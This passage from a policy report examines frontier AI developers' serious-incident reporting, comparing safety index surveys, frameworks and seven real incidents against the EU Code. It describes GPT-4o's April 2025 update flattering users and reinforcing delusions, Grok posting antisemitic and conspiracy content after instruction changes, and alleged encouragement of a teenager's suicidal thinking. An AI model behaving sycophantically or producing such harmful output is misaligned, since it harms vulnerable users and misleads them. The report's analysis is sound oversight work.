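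The institute's entries are hard to compare because they list legal duties for the Chinese companies but only voluntary publications for the others. By November 2025 EU law also required serious incident reports, and the institute summarised Commitment 9 of the Code above the company entries. To treat both groups alike, staff could have cited the AI Act under Anthropic and OpenAI or left the Chinese entries blank. The difference in treatment largely explains why the entries show a reporting framework for three companies and nothing for five.

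The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 with evidence up to 3 June, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, with seven reviewers. It included Mistral AI for the first time. The institute's staff found no commitment by Mistral to notify governments, no public transparency reports and no sharing of information with other developers, although the company had signed the Code.

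The 2026 edition also added an indicator on major safety incidents. It covers cases of serious actual or potential harm and how the company responded to each, so reviewers could consider companies' conduct as well as their promises, but it includes only incidents that became public. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or closer press attention, and the counts don't measure how many other incidents developers knew about.

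### What companies said in the surveys

The Future of Life Institute's surveys give a closer view of companies' internal practices than its document searches do. For the July 2025 edition, companies had from 28 May to 17 June to answer 34 questions. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI did, so the institute had no survey answers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta in the months before the Code.

One question listed five elements of an emergency response capability and asked companies to select the ones they had. The table shows the answers of the two companies that used the list. A dash means the company did not select that element.

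| Element | xAI, June 2025 | Zhipu AI, June 2025 | Z.ai, November 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can quickly tighten safeguards or restrict capabilities, tested in the past year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full live drill in the past year | – | – | Yes |
| Written plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a 24-hour rota | – | Yes | Yes |
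| 24-hour contact protocol with government agencies | – | Yes | Yes |

If Z.ai's answers are right, it held its first drill in at least a year between the two 2025 surveys. It also reported the most complete emergency capability of any company that answered. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but it still got a D for information sharing and a D-minus overall.

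xAI's answer is the strongest evidence in any of these assessments that a large developer lacked part of an incident process before the Code. The company had an obvious reason to select as many items as it honestly could, and it left out the plan, the drill and the government contacts. The description of the plan was demanding, though. A company with a written plan and a named commander but no 24-hour rota would have had to leave the item out. xAI also listed only four technical safety staff, which makes a missing rota plausible, although other engineers could have shared the shifts.

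OpenAI wrote its own answer instead of selecting items. It said it had formal incident response plans for key areas of its operations, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations across functions. It also said its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams coordinated closely. It could restrict what a model could do or roll it back worldwide, and had rolled one back within the past year.

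These details partly fill a gap in OpenAI's answers to the OECD two months earlier, which didn't describe how incidents would be escalated. But they are not specific enough to compare with the Code's deadlines. OpenAI didn't say what the thresholds were or how quickly the response leads had to act. It also didn't mention a drill or a 24-hour contact protocol with government agencies.

The wording of OpenAI's answer changed between the two 2025 editions. In June, OpenAI said it had formal plans for key areas and "continues to iterate on AI safety incident-specific protocols". In the answer that the Future of Life Institute quoted in November, OpenAI said it had formal plans for key areas "including AI safety incident-specific protocols". OpenAI may still have been working out how to handle harm from a model in June and had a formal procedure by November, after the reporting duty began. Or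 someone may have only edited the sentence for style. The June answer is good evidence that OpenAI had an incident response organisation, but weaker evidence that it had a finished procedure for the kind of event the Code covers.

In its July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute also asked companies whether they had a written policy requiring them to notify an outside authority if tests showed that a model exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk. Zhipu AI said its policy required prompt disclosure to a regulator. OpenAI and xAI chose "No policy". Their answer is more informative than the lack of a commitment in their frameworks, because it rules out an unpublished policy, at least for this kind of notification.

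The survey also covered companies' records of their internal use of their models. These records could serve as evidence if an incident arose during development. Zhipu AI and xAI said they required logging of all inputs and outputs from internal use and kept the logs for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred to another of its answers, which did not mention logging.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all returned the 2026 survey, but it added little about their emergency plans. Anthropic answered the question about those plans by citing its Responsible Scaling Policy, its Transparency Hub and a compliance framework dated February 2026. The Future of Life Institute published no answer to that question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

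### Assessments that looked for something else

METR's comparison of safety frameworks contains no finding on incidents because of how METR chose the nine components it compared. METR identified them in August 2024 in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in March 2025 it checked whether nine more companies had included them. This method could not add an element missing from the first three frameworks, however many later companies adopted it. METR would therefore not have counted Microsoft's channels for reporting serious incidents or Amazon's response protocols.

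When METR updated the comparison in December 2025, it added passages from the Code and from SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. Both have rules on reporting incidents, but METR kept the same nine components. It found accountability measures in all twelve frameworks, up from ten in March.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates safety frameworks on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The governance category includes open disclosure of incidents, along with clear responsibility for risks, independent oversight, safety culture and openness about the company's approach to risk. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's assessment for its July 2025 grades on safety frameworks, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D-plus. Incident disclosure was a small part of those grades, so a company could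 get a C whether it disclosed incidents well, badly or not at all. SaferAI's criterion is also about openness, and a company can be open about an incident that it had no plan for handling.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford research centre published in October 2023 and May 2024, measures how much developers disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute calls it an empirical baseline for transparency across the industry. The index is useful for comparing what companies publish, but it cannot show whether they have procedures they don't disclose.

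Academic work can have the same gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews unresolved problems at each stage of managing risks from advanced AI, but leaves out recording and reporting to keep the scope manageable. Most risk management standards include both. The paper also warns that an area with few identified problems is not necessarily well developed and may simply be poorly understood. The same caution applies to company comparisons that have no column for incidents.

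### What "No information found" can prove

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its July 2025 edition that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor implementation. It does not conclude from "No information found" that five of the largest developers had no process for serious incidents.

In OpenAI's entry in the November sheet, the institute's staff recorded that they had found no incident reporting framework, but further down they quoted OpenAI's description of its formal response plans. OpenAI's public submission to the OECD also described its incident records, and the institute counted that account as "substantive" under a different indicator. "No information found" in this sheet is best understood to mean that staff found no public framework for reporting serious incidents to outsiders.

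The timing also counts against the stronger reading. When the institute compiled the November sheet, the AI Act's reporting duty had applied for three months, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all signed up to Commitment 9. It seems much more likely that some of the four had procedures they hadn't published than that none had done anything about a duty they had publicly accepted. And if an entry could stay blank after the law required a process, a blank entry from before August 2025 is weak evidence that the developer had no process.

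A blank entry is some evidence that a company has no incident procedure, but the evidence is weak if most companies with procedures keep them private. As a hypothetical example, suppose five of ten developers have a procedure and four of those five keep it private. An assessor who searches public documents will find one procedure and leave nine entries blank, although four of those nine companies have one. A blank therefore lowers the chance that a given company has a procedure from 50% to about 44%. The drop would be larger if companies usually published their procedures.

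An unpublished process is of little use to anyone who needs to rely on it. A hospital choosing between two models can't tell whether a developer escalates an incident after one injury or only after a thousand. A developer can also loosen a private procedure without anyone outside noticing. By contrast, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Those commitments were public, so outsiders could compare the new texts with the old ones.

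Survey answers only partly solve this problem, because the institute can't verify them. In June 2025 Zhipu AI said it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. In the same edition, the Future of Life Institute urged the company to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, and a year later it still found none. Perhaps Zhipu AI had a different document in mind. Outsiders could question this answer only because they could look for a published framework. They have no similar way to check what the company said about its 24-hour rota or its government contacts.

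An injured person can't use a reporting channel that nobody has announced. The lack of a public record is therefore much stronger evidence that a developer lacks the channels in Measure 9.1 of the Code than that it lacks processes it could run privately.

Publishing an incident-reporting procedure would give employees, customers and regulators something specific to hold a company to, though it would not prove that staff follow the procedure. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that companies' stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Developers have a legitimate reason to keep their detection methods from attackers, but they could still publish their severity levels, internal deadlines and contact points.

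## How companies handled real incidents before August 2025

A company's conduct during a real incident is better evidence of its procedures than a survey answer, because outsiders can sometimes check the dates, fixes and notifications. Seven incidents from before August 2025 can be at least partly reconstructed from public records. Four concern OpenAI, two xAI and one Anthropic.

The incidents in this section aren't a representative sample. Outsiders can study only the incidents that surfaced, usually because users saw the problem, the company had to report it by law, or someone went to a journalist or a lawyer. If a company caught a problem early and fixed it quietly, or never noticed it, the incident won't appear on any list like this one. So the absence of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon here doesn't show that they had fewer incidents or handled them better.

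### The ChatGPT data leak of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI then found that the same bug might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

OpenAI kept frequently used account data in a cache, which its servers reached through a shared pool of connections. Because of a flaw in redis-py, an open-source library, if a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request could then receive it, even if that request came from a different user. The leak began at 1 a.m. Pacific time, when OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancellations.

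A user alerted OpenAI to the bug at 7:50 a.m., according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which Italy's data protection authority fined the company. The bug had been active for almost seven hours by then and remained active for about two more. OpenAI fixed it the same day, sent a patch to the library's maintainers and added checks that data belonged to the user requesting it. It also used its logs to identify who might have been affected, and improved its logging so that it could detect the error as it happened, which the earlier logging had apparently not allowed.

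On 23 March, within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, OpenAI notified the Irish data protection authority and gave the number of people potentially affected in each EU country, including 440 in Italy. It informed the users and published an account of the incident the next day. The Irish authority sent questions on 13 April, and OpenAI answered them two weeks later.

The Italian authority, Garante Privacy, learned of the leak from the press and objected that nobody had notified it. OpenAI had notified the Irish authority on 23 March and said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would pass the information on. Under the GDPR, a company established in the EU can deal mainly with one lead authority, but OpenAI did not found its Irish subsidiary until 24 March. Garante Privacy held that a company without an EU establishment had to notify the authority of every country with affected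 users.

The fine came to €15 million, but only €320,000 of it was for the missing notification. The authority rated that violation low in severity because few Italians were affected and OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly and at least notified someone. The rest was for matters such as the legal basis for training, information for users, age checks and a public information campaign that the authority had ordered.

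The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the Italian authority should have transferred the case to Ireland once the Irish authority became the lead in February 2024. The court did not rule on OpenAI's separate challenge to the finding on notification. The infringements will presumably go to the Irish authority, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment.

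It is still unsettled whether OpenAI notified the right authority in 2023. The same dispute is less likely under the Code, because the main recipient is always the AI Office. But OpenAI met the deadline and still ended up in court over the recipient, so a company's incident response plan has to cover both when to report and whom to notify.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging

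Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Two anonymous people gave this account to the New York Times, whose article The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

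OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack of an internal forum at a meeting in April 2023. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times made the hack public in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting.

According to The Star, OpenAI's executives kept the intrusion private for two reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives saw no threat to national security because they thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. The article doesn't explain why they thought so. The FBI might have been able to check this if OpenAI had reported the intrusion.

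News of the incident spread within OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a programme there on the safety of future AI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He said the dismissal was politically motivated, while OpenAI said it had not resulted from his raising these concerns.

Nobody has published the date of the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it, how the hacker got in or what OpenAI changed afterwards. On procedure, the public record supports only the conclusions that OpenAI's leaders learned of the intrusion and that they decided for themselves whether outsiders needed to know.

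### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025).

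OpenAI spent two days monitoring user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a first statement on 29 April and a longer analysis on 2 May. This is probably the rollback that OpenAI mentioned in its answers to the Future of Life Institute that June.

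In its analysis of 2 May, OpenAI went further than the misuse reports had and tried to explain why its own model and review had failed. During training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score highly. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

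OpenAI also explained why it had released the model anyway. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It had no rule for what to do when testers' impressions contradicted the measured results.

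The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even small updates. The sycophancy tests are a good example of what a root cause analysis is for, because they close a gap that would otherwise have affected the next release too.

OpenAI said much less about the users. It named mental health and emotional over-reliance as concerns, but it didn't say how many complaints it had received or whether it had looked for anyone who came to harm during those days. A company would have to answer these questions to complete a serious incident report under the Code, because the second of the Code's nine items is the harm and who suffered it. OpenAI did not mention contacting any authority.

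### The Grok failures of May and July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported. The answers stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before publishing a statement.

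Users noticed the fault, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In the statement, which VentureBeat quoted, xAI said the change had violated its internal policies and it had conducted a thorough investigation. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review each change. It also announced extra checks on prompt changes and a team to watch around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

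xAI didn't explain how one person could make such a change or why nobody at the company noticed at first. A root cause analysis would have to cover both, particularly because it had happened before. In February 2025 Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalled. Whatever xAI did after February, someone was able to get round its review process three months later.

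A software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July restored outdated instructions to Grok, which started posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

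In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on 12 July, xAI said it had observed the responses on the morning of 8 July and immediately begun investigating. It removed or varied parts of Grok's instructions and compared the results to find the cause. It identified three passages that together led Grok to echo extreme posts. One said Grok was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human. xAI's disclosure is fairly close to what the Code asks for, because it covered the inputs behind the harmful outputs and how xAI had found them.

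The measures xAI announced in May were only partly relevant to the July failure. A stricter review of prompt changes might not catch an update elsewhere in the code. A monitoring team on duty at night should have noticed the posts, but xAI said it noticed the problem only in the morning. The company had told the Future of Life Institute in June that it lacked a written response plan with a 24-hour rota. The team may not have been fully staffed by July, or it may have seen the posts earlier but had no authority to switch Grok off.

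### Anthropic's breaches of its own scaling policy

When Anthropic announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed several ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had been unclear about how and where to note changes to provisional evaluations. Some tests had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

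Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, but nobody outside the company could check that judgement. Anthropic also didn't say when each lapse happened, so it isn't clear how long each went unnoticed.

The third lapse is the most important because a weak evaluation is harder to spot than a late one and can make a model look safer than it is. The company might then release the model with too little protection. If the model later helped someone carry out an attack, the weak evaluation could be the root cause. Anthropic said its models were still well below the relevant thresholds, so the error probably made no difference in this case.

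These breaches show that Anthropic could find, record and sometimes disclose procedural failures without a user complaint or a legal requirement. This is evidence that its noncompliance process worked to some extent, but it doesn't show how the company would have responded if a user had been injured.

### A death that became public through a lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide on 11 April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking for months. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The allegations do not establish what caused his death.

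His parents learned about the conversations when they looked through his phone afterwards. According to their complaint, OpenAI's automated moderation had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody at the company intervened. If so, OpenAI's systems detected and recorded the danger but did not escalate it to anyone who could act.

A post OpenAI published on the day of the lawsuit partly explains how this could happen. Human reviewers looked at conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer urgent cases to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. That choice is defensible, since calling the police can put a person in crisis at further risk. But a company could decline to call the police and still have a specialist review repeated flags or investigate after a death.

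In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This partly explained the general weakness but was not an analysis of Adam's case. The sycophantic update of late April cannot have contributed, because Adam died two weeks before its release.

The lawsuit came about four and a half months after the death. It isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI had connected the flagged account with a death before it was filed. None of the security, privacy and misuse systems described earlier would necessarily have alerted the company to the death.

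### The seven cases against the six steps

The table shows what is publicly known about each step. A dash means neither the company nor the other sources gave relevant details, and "none known" means no public account mentions a report to an authority.

| Case | Finding | Recording | Escalating | Investigating | Reporting to authorities | Retaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak, March 2023 | A user | Affected users traced through logs | Service taken offline the same day | Bug and trigger published | Ireland within 72 hours; Italy not notified | – |
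| OpenAI intrusion, early 2023 | – | – | Executives, staff and board | – | FBI and police not told | – |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User feedback and internal monitoring | Day-by-day timeline | Prompt changed on the third day, then rollback | Causes in training and review published | None known | – |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users | Time of the prompt change | Stopped within hours | Trigger published, but not how it passed review | None known | – |
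| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, by its own account | Start time and duration | Disabled after 16 hours | Three instructions identified | None known | – |
| Anthropic policy breaches, published October 2024 | Anthropic | List of lapses | – | Risk judged minimal | None known | – |
| Death of a user, April 2025 | His parents; automated flags, as alleged | Flags, as alleged | No intervention, as alleged | General weakness in long conversations | None known | – |

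Companies' investigation of real incidents looks much better than their safety frameworks, which barely mentioned investigation, would suggest. OpenAI and xAI both traced bad behaviour by a model to specific causes within days, partly because they had recently made the changes responsible and could reverse and test them. A harmful conversation that resulted from no particular change would be much harder to explain.

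The last column is empty because no company said how long it would keep its files. OpenAI presumably kept some records of the leak for about two months, since it answered the Italian authority's questions about it on 19 May 2023. But the investigation was still open then, and few companies would delete evidence during one, so this doesn't show how long OpenAI normally kept records.

### Which cases would have been reportable under the Code

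The next table gives the closest category of harm for each case and the date by which a first report would have been due if the Code had applied throughout and all three companies had signed its safety and security chapter. Each deadline is counted from the day the company is known to have been aware of the problem.

| Case | Closest category | First report due | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak | Fundamental rights | 4 April 2023 | Probably not, because the model played no part |
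| OpenAI intrusion | Serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after discovery, date unknown | Unclear |
| GPT-4o update | Serious harm to health | 12 May 2025 | Not on the published facts |
| Grok, May 2025 | Fundamental rights | 29 May 2025 | Doubtful |
| Grok, July 2025 | Fundamental rights | 23 July 2025 | Arguable |
| Anthropic policy breaches | None | – | No |
| Death of a user | Death | 5 September 2025, if OpenAI learned of it from the lawsuit | Yes, if the model's involvement was reasonably likely |

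Adam's death is the clearest case, and OpenAI could have reported it while still disputing legal responsibility. But OpenAI's duty to report it to the AI Office is less certain than the table suggests. Adam died before the reporting duty began, though the lawsuit was filed more than three weeks after it began. GPT-4o was already on the market before August 2025, so it had the later compliance deadline. The death also happened in California, and the Act's definition doesn't specify where harm has to occur.

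The intrusion is harder to classify. The Commission's guidance covers serious breaches that affect the model or its physical infrastructure, and the hacker reached neither, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it didn't have to report the intrusion. But details of a model's design might help someone copy or attack it, so whether a report was required depends on exactly what the hacker took. The executives' two reasons for staying silent would not have decided this, because the Code doesn't make reporting depend on whether customers' data was involved or whether the attacker worked for a foreign state.

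It is hard to say whether Grok's posts infringed obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, because offensive output does not automatically do so. The July posts come closer than those in May because they attacked people on the basis of religion and ethnicity. The fault lay in the instructions and not in the model itself, but that would not have helped xAI, since the model still produced the posts. The ChatGPT data leak may well have infringed data protection law, but the model did not cause it, and it would have happened in the same way on a website without AI.

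Based on what OpenAI has published, the GPT-4o update looks like a near miss that would not have required its own report. If OpenAI later reported that flattery from the same model had harmed a user, that report should include the April episode as a related pattern. The conclusion would also change if OpenAI had found a user who came to serious harm between 24 and 29 April, so it matters whether anyone looked for such cases.

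Companies could usually have reported on time. OpenAI published its full analysis of the GPT-4o update ten days before the hypothetical deadline, and xAI explained the July failure eleven days before. OpenAI had also notified Ireland of the data leak within three days. None of the cases disrupted critical infrastructure, so they don't show whether companies could have met the shortest deadline, which is two days. In the cases closest to being reportable, the harder part would have been recognising that the event counted as a serious incident.

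### Who found the problems and who was told

Users or their families were the first people known to have detected the problem in three of the seven cases, and user feedback contributed to detection in a fourth. This is weak evidence that companies' own monitoring was poor, because problems that users notice are more likely to reach the news, and so to be included here, than problems caught by internal alarms. Still, outside reports were sometimes the first warning, and a company with no good way to receive them would have reacted later. In the data leak, one user's message came two hours before the exposure ended.

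The data leak is the only case known to have led a company to notify a public authority, and the one to which a law with a deadline most clearly applied. It is also the only case in which the company counted the people affected. The GDPR requires an approximate number, and OpenAI produced one for each country within three days. No law required a count in the cases where a model misbehaved, and neither OpenAI nor xAI published one. This suggests that information about victims was missing more because companies did not have to report it than because they could not find it, although a leaked card number is easier to trace than harm to someone's mental health.

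When OpenAI's chatbot flattered its users in April 2025, no authority was responsible for receiving a report about it, and OpenAI told the public instead. The lack of other notifications therefore doesn't mean that companies were hiding incidents from regulators.

Companies disclosed incidents fastest when the public already knew about them. OpenAI and xAI explained the data leak, the GPT-4o update and both Grok failures within about five days, after users had been posting examples online. The intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system, which users could not see, stayed secret for more than a year. Anthropic's disclosure of its policy breaches is the exception to this pattern, but the breaches were minor and admitting them reflected fairly well on the company.

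The intrusion is also the only case in which a company is known to have recognised an incident, discussed it at the highest level and chosen not to tell the authorities. Outsiders know about it because two people spoke to a reporter. These seven cases cannot be used to estimate how many similar decisions never became public.

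## What developers built after the Code

In April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework mentioned incidents only in an appendix on security controls. About a year later, the company described a dedicated plan for AI safety incidents, running from the first complaint to a report to the authorities. Additions like this are probably the best public evidence of what had been missing, but a process described in a 2026 document may have existed earlier. California also began to require incident reports five months after the EU did, so not every addition can be attributed to the EU.

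### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. The text is undated, but the website TensorFeed dates it to May 2026. SB 53 has required a published framework since 1 January 2026, so an earlier version or another document presumably met that requirement until then. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

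The incident section is about two pages long and summarises OpenAI's unpublished AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

OpenAI can learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a support ticket, a reporting form, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff then follow the plan to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. A response team contains the incident and determines its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then works on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective. It also checks whether any law requires a report, and whether it should contact anyone voluntarily. If a report is required, OpenAI collects the information and sends it by the deadline.

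The plan uses its own definitions, which OpenAI describes as "optimized for operational decision-making", and leaves the legal question for a separate check. This is sensible, because a support agent can't be expected to know how EU and Californian definitions differ. OpenAI describes the legal check as part of its response but doesn't specify when it happens. The timing matters because a company could become aware of its model's involvement during triage, which would start the Code's deadline. If the lawyers saw a case only after the investigation, a two-day deadline would already have passed.

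The plan could have helped in the invented case of the miscalculated drug dose. Support tickets are now one of its channels, so a support agent who recognised the problem in the clinic's message would have somewhere to send it. The plan also covers anything that frontier safety laws require developers to report, which in the EU includes a single death.

### The new text against the old one

The table compares OpenAI's two frameworks. "Example" marks a measure that OpenAI named only as a possibility, and a dash means the framework contains nothing relevant.

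| Step | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Monitoring of harmful requests (example) | Monitoring, staff, users, regulators, press, off-platform activity |
| Recording | Breaches of the framework; agent actions (example) | Lessons from a retrospective, if OpenAI holds one |
| Escalating | Fast track for severe harm; security staff on call | Severity assessment and notice to internal teams for any AI safety incident |
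| Investigating | Review of whether safeguards are still sufficient | Root cause, scope and impact, then longer-term fixes |
| Reporting to authorities | Channels to law enforcement (example) | A check for legal duties, then a report by the deadline |
| Retaining | – | – |

The change was probably smaller than it looks in this comparison. OpenAI had already described incident logs and root cause analyses to the OECD in April 2025, and the response plan may well be the finished version of the protocols it mentioned to the Future of Life Institute that June.

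Two elements look new. OpenAI now names the press and regulators as sources of warnings, whereas its earlier accounts focused on users, researchers and its own monitoring. It also describes checking, as a regular step, whether the law requires it to report an AI safety incident. In April 2025 it had told the OECD only that it made disclosures "where required".

The framework also connects incidents to later decisions about risk. OpenAI lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, as specified in Measure 1.2 of the Code. For models covered by the AI Act, a serious incident can lead OpenAI to update the Model Report, where it justifies releasing the model. The earlier framework had a weaker version of this link, in which evidence that a safeguard was failing led to a review of that safeguard.

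Legal responsibility is clearer too. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the company's most capable models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI had no such subsidiary at the time of the 2023 data leak.

The framework still has no severity scale, no internal time limits and no named person in charge of the response. It doesn't mention near misses or say how long OpenAI keeps incident files. These details may be in the unpublished plan.

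### Anthropic put incidents in a separate document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called it the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic said in the announcement that the framework covered how it responds to safety incidents, but didn't describe the response. By mid-2026 the company was citing a version dated February.

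Anthropic also said that much of the framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". It then named its Responsible Scaling Policy and the system cards it publishes with new models, neither of which is a way of handling harm after release. The statement is good evidence about risk assessment, but it gives little indication of whether Anthropic already had a process for reporting incidents or had to build one.

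Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stayed in force for more than six months after the EU duty began, until Anthropic replaced it with a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026. The main text of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer contains the promise to write procedures for incident scenarios and rehearse them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on catastrophic risks and will meet further legal requirements through separate documents.

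Anthropic's process for reporting noncompliance, already the most developed in its policy, changed in smaller ways and still covers the company's own conduct. Staff can now report a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to document reports and findings, and to update the board quarterly on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It also says it may tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

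In the longer term, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. This would help with incidents during development, which the AI Act's preamble also covers. Anthropic links the plan to models that can automate its researchers' work, so the plan isn't evidence that such logs existed in 2025 or exist now.

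Anthropic seems to have had, or to have been writing, what it called an "incident response protocol" about ten months before the EU duty began. In an October 2024 note on its page of policy updates (2026), the company wrote that it would use insights from the protocol, among other sources, to keep its filters up to date. It also planned that, when a new jailbreak appeared, staff would start a patch, change the model's instructions if the patch was not ready, and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. These were non-binding plans for future safeguards.

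### The other developers

Most other companies published less about incidents, or published nothing new that can be dated after the Code. The table lists the versions with a known date. Meta and xAI may have later versions, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts both among the five companies that published and updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached.

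| Developer | Document and date | What it adds on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025; 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Not among the main announced changes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Incident monitoring as a way to identify new risks |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Unclear |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Nothing new; it already listed response protocols |
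| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Predates the duty |
| Mistral AI | No published framework in METR's December 2025 list | – |

Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework in response to new rules but said little about incidents. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) gave more detail on how it identifies risks and explicitly decides whether they are acceptable, two steps that are also in the Code. Version 3.1 added an earlier warning level for certain capabilities and a higher security standard against misuse, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Neither change concerns harm that has already happened. Google had signed the Code, so it presumably prepared an incident process elsewhere.

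xAI's timing is suggestive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates its Risk Management Framework to 18 days after the EU duty began. California's bill was not yet law, which makes the EU the likelier influence. But xAI's earlier framework had been a draft since February, so the August version could simply have been the final text it already owed. METR found accountability measures in this version but not in the draft, though these don't amount to an incident process.

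Microsoft's incident response programme and its use of incident monitoring, both described in 2026, are slightly better evidence of change. As with OpenAI, the programme may have existed before it was described.

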